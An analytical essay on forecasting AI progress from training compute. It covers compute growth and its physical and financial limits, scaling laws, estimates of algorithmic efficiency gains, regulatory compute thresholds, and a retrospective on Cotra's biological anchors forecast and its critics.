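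They were right that the 3.4-month doubling in training compute would not last. If it had, a training run the size of Grok 4's would have appeared in the autumn of 2022, almost three years before it did. But growth slowed rather than stopped. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, which is still far faster than before 2012.

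Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Four more years at that rate would raise its annual spending from about $40 billion to about $10 trillion. No company could pay that without an enormous rise in revenue, so a forecast that extends well beyond 2030 must assume either that spending growth slows or that AI has already transformed the economy.

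Chips impose a tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the growth rate of the largest training runs. A developer's training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips if it takes a larger share of them or trains for longer, but neither can go on indefinitely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so even if they took all of it, their share would grow only three- to fivefold. The shortage in 2025 was in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not in processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

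Epoch AI estimates power demand by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws, then by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. For 100,000 chips of 700 watts, this comes to about 138 megawatts. A million such chips would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce.

Training time has a less obvious limit. A developer could always train a model for longer, but a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor g each year, and that a run of L years has to finish on a fixed date. A longer run must start earlier, with worse chips and methods, so what it achieves is proportional to

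L / g^L

This is largest when L = 1 / ln(g). Epoch AI estimates that each year chips become 1.35 times better for the same money and algorithms three times better. Multiplying the two gives g = 4.05, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches the median of Epoch AI's fuller calculation (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months).

The length of training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 large models. At that rate, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* instead uses a full year as the limit and puts the date around 2029.

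Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, and after ten years the largest run would be 29 times smaller than if the old trend had continued. Developers could use more chips to make up the difference, but they would reach the limits on money, supply and power sooner.

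### Which operations to count

Epoch AI counts floating-point operations without adjusting for the precision of the numbers, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers. For some older systems, it counts whole-number operations instead.

Lohn and Musser found that the price of a computation had not fallen since 2017. Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, did only 5% more full-precision operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor, but Nvidia had made training two to three times faster by using less precise operations. Part of the growth in compute therefore comes from cheaper, less precise operations, though a factor of two or three is small next to the thousandfold growth since 2020.

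Deciding which stages of training to count can make a bigger difference. Modern models first learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text (pre-training) and are then refined (post-training). According to an essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, pre-training took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so the choice hardly mattered then. Since then, compute for reasoning training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems, has grown about tenfold every three to five months.

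Developers also use compute outside the model's own training. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took only 3% of the compute to train. That 3% is the compute needed to make the student once the teacher exists. Making it from scratch also requires training BERT, which brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, about 34 times as much.

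Other omissions are smaller. Generating artificial training text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, and the essay calls this a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI itself excludes the compute used to generate such text, and adds pre-training and post-training compute without weighting them. A forecaster can use any of these definitions, as long as every entry in the series follows the same one.

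### Leaks and legal thresholds

Leaked benchmark questions don't change how much compute a training run uses, but they do affect compute estimates based on test scores. Epoch AI sometimes makes such estimates when developers disclose too little. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the scores of a model whose compute is unknown. Epoch AI did this for several language models in a search for models above 10^25 FLOP. For image and video models, it used measures such as people's preferences.

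Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on the science test GPQA Diamond rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. If leaked answers raised a model's score by 6 points, a compute estimate based on that relationship would be too high by a factor of 10^(6/12), or about 3.2. Using many benchmarks reduces the error unless they have all leaked. It would also be circular to use compute estimates inferred from scores to show that compute predicts scores, and Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude them from such analyses.

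Compute has its own incentive problem, because governments have written it into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which gives its developer extra duties. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Developers who want to avoid such duties have a reason to keep the official count low.

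A model just above the line would lose little capability by dropping below it. Cutting its training run from 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to 0.99 × 10^25 would lower its GPQA Diamond score by about one point, by Denain's figure. A developer could also move work to where the rules don't count it. The essay on training stages lists several ways: distilling a small model from a large one, training separate "reward models" to grade the model's answers, or improving the finished model with search and coding tools. The US order also left out compute used to generate artificial training text, which the EU counts.

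Developers have good commercial reasons to do all of this anyway, so a distilled model is not evidence of evasion. A forecaster who relied on the official count would still underestimate what the models can do.

The leading developers have much less incentive to stay below the EU threshold. Grok 4's compute is about 50 times the threshold, and at 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, staying below it would have lowered its score by about 20 points. The threshold should therefore distort the figures mainly for models slightly above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. It also considers thresholds that move with the largest training run. Under such a rule, a developer avoiding the duties would always have to stay some way behind the leader.

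### Scaling laws and training error

The best evidence that compute has predictable effects comes from scaling laws for training error. For a language model, this error is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. An error of 0 would mean perfect prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known formulas in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

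error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. Starting from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and increasing both by the same factor, the formula gives:

| Compute, relative to GPT-3 | Predicted error | Perplexity |
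|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.80 | 6.1 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the error. A perplexity of 7.4 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 7.4 equally likely options.

This table doesn't show whether a model with an error of 1.85 can fix a bug or prove a theorem. In late 2026, OpenAI published the perplexity of its models after pre-training and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. The AI blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the chart, although they were released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, which the measure doesn't cover. Some of the pattern may also be an artefact, since the models split text into tokens differently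 and OpenAI tested them on little text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of the chart.

### From compute to test scores

David Owen tested the further premise that compute predicts benchmark scores in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). The study covered 11 model architectures whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, and extrapolated their scores to models with ten times more compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, and by 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks.

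The average is easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. A 6-point error is small enough for a useful forecast of general progress, but an 18-point error is larger than the gain Denain found on GPQA Diamond for a tenfold increase in compute. A forecast of one ability could therefore easily be wrong about whether the next model has it. Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores using curves based on Owen's study.

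Denain's later comparison also supports a link between compute and benchmark scores, with large qualifications. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models did no better than chance on GPQA Diamond. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, but with much more scatter. On both tests, newer models did better than older ones with the same compute. The comparison left out many of the best models, including o1, because nobody had an estimate of their compute.

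OpenAI's o1 shows how far such a relationship can miss. The essay by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers compares it with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77%, with reasoning training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. At 12 points per tenfold, a tenth more compute should add half a point, and a gain of 29 points should take about 260 times as much. (Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, which uses compute but not training compute.)

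Models can also improve less than their training compute suggests. Grok 4's pre-training used more data than any earlier model's, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A forecaster who ranked these models by training compute would have put GPT-5 behind both Grok 4 and GPT-4.5.

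The evidence on time horizons depends on which models one compares. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Across all the models, those with ten times the compute had horizons about five times as long, and compute accounted for 73% of the variation in horizons. Release date was a better predictor. It reflects both better algorithms and more compute, so the fivefold figure combines the two effects.

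Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separated the effects of compute and algorithms by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in compute. The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all 30 data points. Compute explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon, over about four orders of magnitude.

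The gains seemed to level off for the largest models. This may be because Llama's developers trained every size on the same text, so the largest had relatively little data for its size. When the researchers used the Chinchilla law to correct for this, the fit improved to 95%. They don't regard the result as decisive, because it covers only two families. They also inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores, and measured the Llama models' horizons less carefully than METR usually does. Within those limits, this is the best evidence here that more compute brings longer horizons when little else changes. The link to useful work is less certain, since Merali's experiments found it among translators but not reliably in other professions.

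### Growth in compute and growth in capability

Even if more compute always helps, fast growth in compute doesn't necessarily mean fast progress. Garfinkel made this objection to OpenAI's analysis in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI. Observers already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. When they learned that compute had grown faster than they had thought, they should have concluded that each doubling had produced less progress than they had thought.

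The 300,000-fold growth in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero amounts to about 18 doublings. The older two-year doubling time would have given 2.6 over the same five years. Whatever progress AI made in that period, each doubling of compute produced about a seventh as much of it as someone assuming the older rate would have thought. Faster growth is also harder to sustain, so Garfinkel thought that progress would soon slow, with disappointing results. People usually draw that conclusion in other fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but find new drugs at the same rate as before, people don't take the spending as a sign of imminent breakthroughs.

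Garfinkel also suggested a possible answer to the objection. If independent evidence, such as the computing power of the brain, shows how much compute a very capable system needs, then faster growth in compute does bring that system closer. Cotra's later report uses this reasoning, and most of its uncertainty is about how much compute is needed. Comparing models within a family gives another answer, because it estimates the return on compute directly instead of inferring it from two trends that happened to rise together. Even with these answers, the growth rate of compute alone doesn't measure how fast AI is improving.

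### What spending plans reveal

Unlike benchmark scores, compute can be estimated ahead of time from companies' plans, because they must order chips and build data centres before they can train a model. When Astra came out, PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was already describing plans to bring 400,000 chips online for what would come next.

Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast on such plans. They start from

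horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithms)

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. They assume that algorithms improve in proportion to the compute that companies spend on experiments, and that this grows in step with training compute. Horizon growth is then a fixed multiple of compute growth. If compute growth halved, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14.

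The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI is projected to complete month-long software tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Forecasts that only extend METR's trend do not include the slowdown.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about algorithms. The researchers exclude the possibility that AI systems could speed up research without more compute for experiments. If that happened, progress would not slow in step with spending. Data from 2019 to 2025 can't show whether the assumption is right, because compute and horizons both grew steadily over that period, and any two steady trends look proportional.

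Spending is also an imperfect guide to how much compute a single training run will use. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. A forecaster who knew the budget in advance would have expected a larger run. OpenAI had shifted its effort towards post-training, which brought better returns, but could not yet run post-training at the scale of GPT-4.5.

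To convert dollars into FLOP, Whitfill and colleagues also had to guess which chips OpenAI used, at what price and how intensively. Past spending gives little warning of new models. When Epoch AI compares companies' research spending with their training runs, it matches each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. Plans for data centres extend further ahead, but OpenAI's projections end in 2030. For later years, Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate, the same kind of extrapolation that forecasters use with benchmark scores.

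## How much capability a unit of compute buys, and why that kept changing

Developers get far more capability out of a FLOP in 2026 than they did in 2012, although the operation itself is the same. OpenAI compared the change to inflation. A fixed amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, so comparisons between the two years need an adjustment, as they do with dollars. That adjustment requires knowing how fast capability per FLOP is rising, and published estimates range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year.

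### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a developer needed 10^23 FLOP to reach some level in 2020 and another needed only 10^22 in 2023, the efficiency gain is tenfold. Effective compute combines this gain with the compute itself:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

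With a tenfold gain in efficiency since 2020, a 2023 training run of 10^24 FLOP has 10^25 FLOP of effective compute, the amount a developer using 2020 methods would have needed to make an equally good model. Yearly growth rates multiply too, so if training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Cotra also multiplied compute by efficiency in the biological anchors forecast.

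The term "algorithmic" is too narrow, because the measured gains also come from better training data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements to algorithms, data quality and training techniques together, and an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that most of the gain may come from data.

### How benchmarks get back into the forecast

Researchers usually use a benchmark to measure how much the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They choose a score, find models from different years that reached it, and compare the compute used to train them. Anything that raises newer models' scores without making them more capable in general will look like an efficiency gain.

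When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained older models on multiple-choice questions, the compute those models needed to beat chance on MMLU fell about 17-fold. Someone using MMLU to measure algorithmic progress would count the effect of this test practice as more than two and a half years of progress, assuming efficiency improves threefold a year.

Saturation is also a problem, because the chosen score must be achievable for older models and still informative about newer ones. Epoch AI says the evidence is poor partly because few measures of capability stay in use long enough to show a long-run trend. Combining benchmarks into a single scale covers a wider range of capability, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their scale inherits the faults of its component benchmarks, which are probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning.

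A forecaster who chose compute because benchmarks are unreliable still needs benchmarks to work out how much capability that compute produces. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed error at predicting text avoids some of the benchmarks' faults, but that error doesn't show what work a model can do.

Epoch AI argues in an essay that training for benchmarks should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models' gains carry over to other tasks to some extent. It doesn't estimate how much they carry over. The experiment on MMLU suggests that the distortion can be large when a researcher relies on one test.

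### What each estimate held fixed

The first widely used estimate came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's 2020 analysis for OpenAI. They mostly used public re-implementations of image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet test. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute than in 2012. The requirement had halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year.

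Efficiency improved faster on other tasks. The transformer beat an earlier translation system with 61 times less compute three years later, a gain of almost fourfold a year. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor at Go, with eight times less compute after one year. A new version of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, surpassed the original with five times less compute after three months. Four such gains in a year would compound to 625-fold, so comparing two models released close together is a poor guide to the long-run rate. Hernandez and Brown warned that they had few data points on few tasks.

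The estimate for language models was higher. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell about threefold a year. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 for this estimate.

Ho and colleagues then used their stitched scale for the same purpose in 2025. They assumed that

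capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Models of different sizes from one family have nearly the same b, so the researchers could estimate k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The estimates averaged 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability.

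Software improvements, measured by b, added 0.297 units a year among the best models, roughly half of their total annual gain of 0.55 units. To get the same 0.297 units from compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The result depends heavily on which family sets k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain a year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
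| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

If k is smaller, compute accounts for less of the improvement in AI and software accounts for more. It also takes more compute to match any given rise in b. Each family had only four models, so whether the answer is 4 or 20 depends on just 12 models.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025 by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a still higher estimate. It used the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, which averages several benchmarks. For each of a range of scores, the researcher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold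 a year, and an average with subjective weights showed about 60-fold. One score level gave 30,000-fold, which Epoch AI treats as an obvious outlier. The researcher's overall estimate, which also took other work into account, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The differences grow quickly when a forecaster compounds them:

| Estimate | Fixed level of performance | Gain a year | Gain over five years |
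|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2020) | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 1.72 | 15 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | error at predicting text | 3 | 243 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | capability on the stitched scale | 6 | 7,776 |
| MIRI (2025), median | score on the Intelligence Index | 16 | about 1 million |
| MIRI (2025), weighted average | score on the Intelligence Index | 60 | about 780 million |

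Even the choice between annual growth factors of 3 and 6 changes effective compute by a factor of 32 after five years, which is as much as the largest training runs grow in a little over two years.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, while the 2025 estimates also include some gains from post-training. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a review by the forecaster Eli Lifland, shows the effect of this choice. He finds that most estimates at a fixed text-prediction error, MMLU score or GPQA score fall between 2.5-fold and 3.5-fold a year, but his overall best guess is 6.3-fold.

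Catching up with an existing model is also easier than overtaking the best one. OpenAI described two stages of progress, in which a new capability typically takes a great deal of compute the first time and later versions achieve it with much less. Later developers know that the goal is achievable, and they may be able to train on the first model's outputs. Epoch AI points out that this kind of training, called distillation, doesn't fit the concept of effective compute well. If the largest existing model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce its abilities, but it can't give a developer the abilities of a larger model, because there is no such model to learn from.

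The catch-up rate is the right rate for predicting when many developers will be able to match today's best model. Forecasting the best models of 2040 requires the other rate, for which there is less direct evidence.

Catch-up estimates also depend on how efficient the first model was. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. The difference arose because the two companies had different methods at the same time. Treating it as a month of algorithmic progress would imply an implausible yearly gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

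Studies that fit one rate of progress to every developer ignore differences between developers. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the growth rate in one such study up to nine times too high. Compute figures are also missing for many closed models, and no estimate fully covers post-training, which has driven much of the recent improvement.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three figures that agree much better. The compute needed halves every eight months according to Epoch AI, every six according to a guess by Dario Amodei, and every seven and a half according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last figure is based on the cost of reaching a given benchmark score, which fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after the researchers limited the data to open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Because that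 figure measures the cost of running models, not the compute needed to train them, and Amodei's is an informed guess, their agreement with Epoch AI's estimate of training efficiency is weak confirmation.

Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but does much worse on MMLU. The relationship between compute and scores among such models implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. But newer models owe much of their lead on MMLU to practice with multiple-choice questions, so this comparison probably overstates the gain in general ability.

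After reviewing this evidence, the essay's author estimated a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but said the guess might change from day to day. The author also found the figure suspicious. It implies that the methods used in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, were about a million times as efficient as those used in GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different.

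Better data could explain part of this. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and partly artificial text, much of it aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Data aimed at particular tasks also makes the measurement problem worse, because it will raise scores most on tests of those tasks.

### Gains that depend on the scale of training

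The other explanation is that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by trying to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Researchers first removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer, such as its activation function or its method of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had each reduced the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from adopting the transformer itself, gave a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped.

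They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the main design for language models before the transformer, at a range of sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap widened with scale, and they extrapolated that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

At 2023 levels of compute, the extrapolated gain over the LSTM was 3,360-fold. Switching to an early transformer accounted for a factor of 352. The Chinchilla scaling law, which showed that developers should train a model of a given size on more text, added a factor of 3.7. All other improvements together contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

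When a method saves more compute in larger runs, the algorithmic progress a researcher measures depends on the baseline. Suppose a new method saves a factor of 10 in a run of 10^18 FLOP and a factor of 100 in a run of 10^22. Developers adopt it at the smaller size and then scale up to the larger. A researcher who compares their models with the old method will see the efficiency gain grow tenfold, although nobody has invented anything since, while one who compares them with the first model to use the new method will see no algorithmic progress.

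The usual formula for effective compute multiplies growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency, treating the two as separate. If efficiency gains depend on scale, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues build a similar link into their forecast of time horizons, but their reason is that testing new ideas takes compute.

Gundlach and colleagues have good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale in small models. Their largest model had 29 million parameters, so extending the result to the training runs of 2023 requires extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI adds that AI recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

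### What happened to the biological anchors forecast

In 2020, Cotra forecast a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Such AI doesn't exist yet, so critics can compare her date only with other forecasts. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a current range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, and Epoch AI puts her latest estimate in the 2030s.

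Her framework held up better than the date she forecast. Progress since 2020 has depended on huge increases in compute, as she expected, and according to the essay, her assumptions about spending and chip prices were close. She did not allow for training runs becoming longer. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200% a year, which is the threefold annual growth reported in the 2024 study.

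Cotra had relied mainly on OpenAI's result for AlexNet. She also cited software for scheduling and similar optimisation problems, whose running time on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. Her other source was a 2013 review of six fields, for which a colleague put the halving time between 13 and 36 months. She chose a slower rate, a halving every two to three years, both because she worried about narrow benchmarks and because she thought a transformative model might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

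Both the source and the adjustment delayed her date. The essay puts the distance from GPT-3 to the required compute at about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings. With Cotra's long-run assumptions for chips and spending, the time needed is:

| Compute requirement halves every | Doublings of effective compute a year | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months (Cotra's choice) | 1.3 | 31 |
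| 16 months (AlexNet) | 1.65 | 24 |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 2.5 | 16 |

Cotra's adjustment added about seven years, and the slow AlexNet rate added another eight. AlexNet's accuracy was an old and easy target by 2019, and the essay reports that measured progress can be ten times faster on harder tasks. This benchmark understated algorithmic progress, although Cotra had worried that benchmarks would overstate it.

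Different accounts of the error give different growth rates, partly because they describe different quantities:

| Growth a year | What it describes | Years for twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | effective compute under Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, and in the original version of a later model by Tom Davidson | 30 |
| 3.6-fold | effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected, according to the essay | 22 |
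| 10.7-fold | effective compute in Epoch AI's data, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and efficiency 3-fold | 12 |
| 12-fold | the same, with physical compute growing 4-fold | 11 |

(Davidson's model, published in 2023, added the effect of AI speeding up its own development.)

The figure 3.6 appears twice in the essay, once for all the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and once for actual growth in physical compute alone. The first use is hard to reconcile with Cotra's long-run assumptions. If algorithms improved 1.3-fold a year, physical compute would have to grow 2.8-fold a year to give 3.6, and her assumptions after 2025 give only 1.9-fold. She expected spending to grow faster before 2025, so 3.6 may fairly describe her forecast for those years, but not for the decades after.

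The share of the error that algorithmic progress explains depends on the starting figure. On a logarithmic scale, it explains about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only 57% of the gap between 2.5 and 10.7. Growth in physical compute explains the rest. Algorithmic progress is the largest single source of error in both cases, but physical compute accounts for more of the error when the starting figure is 2.5.

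The essay also reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of 2030 for automating the whole economy, instead of about 2040. The new growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from assuming that AI could already automate a few per cent of AI research, which lowered the compute required from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32.

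Errors in a growth rate compound every year. The change from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold growth brought the date in Cotra's report forward as much as lowering the compute requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude would have. A reader in 2020 might have expected the anchors to cause most of the trouble, since her estimates of that requirement ranged over some 22 orders of magnitude.

### The critics and the defence

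Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method altogether. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, a change that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Aeroplanes went from impossible to possible to build between 1900 and 1920, and a falling cost of flight would not have predicted it. He also argued that AI would arrive before Cotra's date, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than she expected or because researchers facing a 30-year wait would look for something better and find it.

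*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such replacement had appeared by 2026. Progress had mostly followed measurable trends, with one change of pace around 2010, before Cotra's forecast, and another around 2024. The essay accepts the argument about two routes, because AI seems to have taken the first. Yudkowsky's point about breakthroughs still identifies a real gap in the measurements, since efficiency trends start only after a breakthrough. OpenAI made a related point in 2020, that the first method to achieve a new capability may reduce the compute required from an impossible amount to a merely large one, and that nobody can observe the size of that reduction.

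The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objected that the forecast amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, would continue. The essay answers that every forecast needs background assumptions, and that current progress seems likely to reach the goal before Moore's law ends. Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had put her effort into the wrong parts of the model, and the example given, her brief treatment of algorithmic progress, turned out to be the better criticism.

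Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the forecast for using single values for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. A range of values would have given more weight to early dates. As published, the forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also predicted faster algorithmic progress.

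The best defence of Cotra's forecast is that critics can identify what went wrong, because Cotra stated each assumption separately. Correcting the growth rates produces dates close to those that forecasters now give. A bare guess that AI was 30 years away could not have been corrected this way. This defends the framework more than it defends compute as a measure, because the largest correction was to the conversion from compute to capability. The corrected rate also comes from language models predicting text, whereas Cotra wanted the rate for a transformative model, which nobody has measured.

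### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 complicates the use of training compute as a measure of progress. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier. The exact amounts are uncertain, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

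On the stitched scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at high effort, 2.65. The gap of 0.56 is about a year's progress for the best models. With the average k of 0.168, closing it through compute alone would take e^(0.56/0.168), or 28 times as much compute. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, so by this formula its methods were more than 28 times as efficient. The k values from the separate Llama families give multiples from 16 to about 106 instead of 28. A forecast based on a smooth yearly rate of algorithmic progress would not have predicted such a jump in half a year.

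Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice to the different returns on pre-training and post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and still spend only $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and its competitors were already ahead in coding.

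GPT-4.5 gained about as much from extra compute as earlier models had. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models to predict how well a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should perform, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. On the stitched scale, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above the first GPT-4, while a tenfold increase in compute should add about 0.39. OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models, but because extra compute still helped, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more of it than GPT-4.5 once developers had scaled up post-training.

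Reasoning training offered a way to improve models with less compute. According to Epoch AI, it raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero from 10% to 71% on AIME, a mathematics competition, using a fifth as much compute as pre-training. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 95% on MATH Level 5, against 50% for GPT-4o. Reasoning models also use extra compute to answer questions. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, depending on how their developers divided it between pre-training and reasoning training, and the same model can perform at several levels, depending on how much compute it uses to answer.

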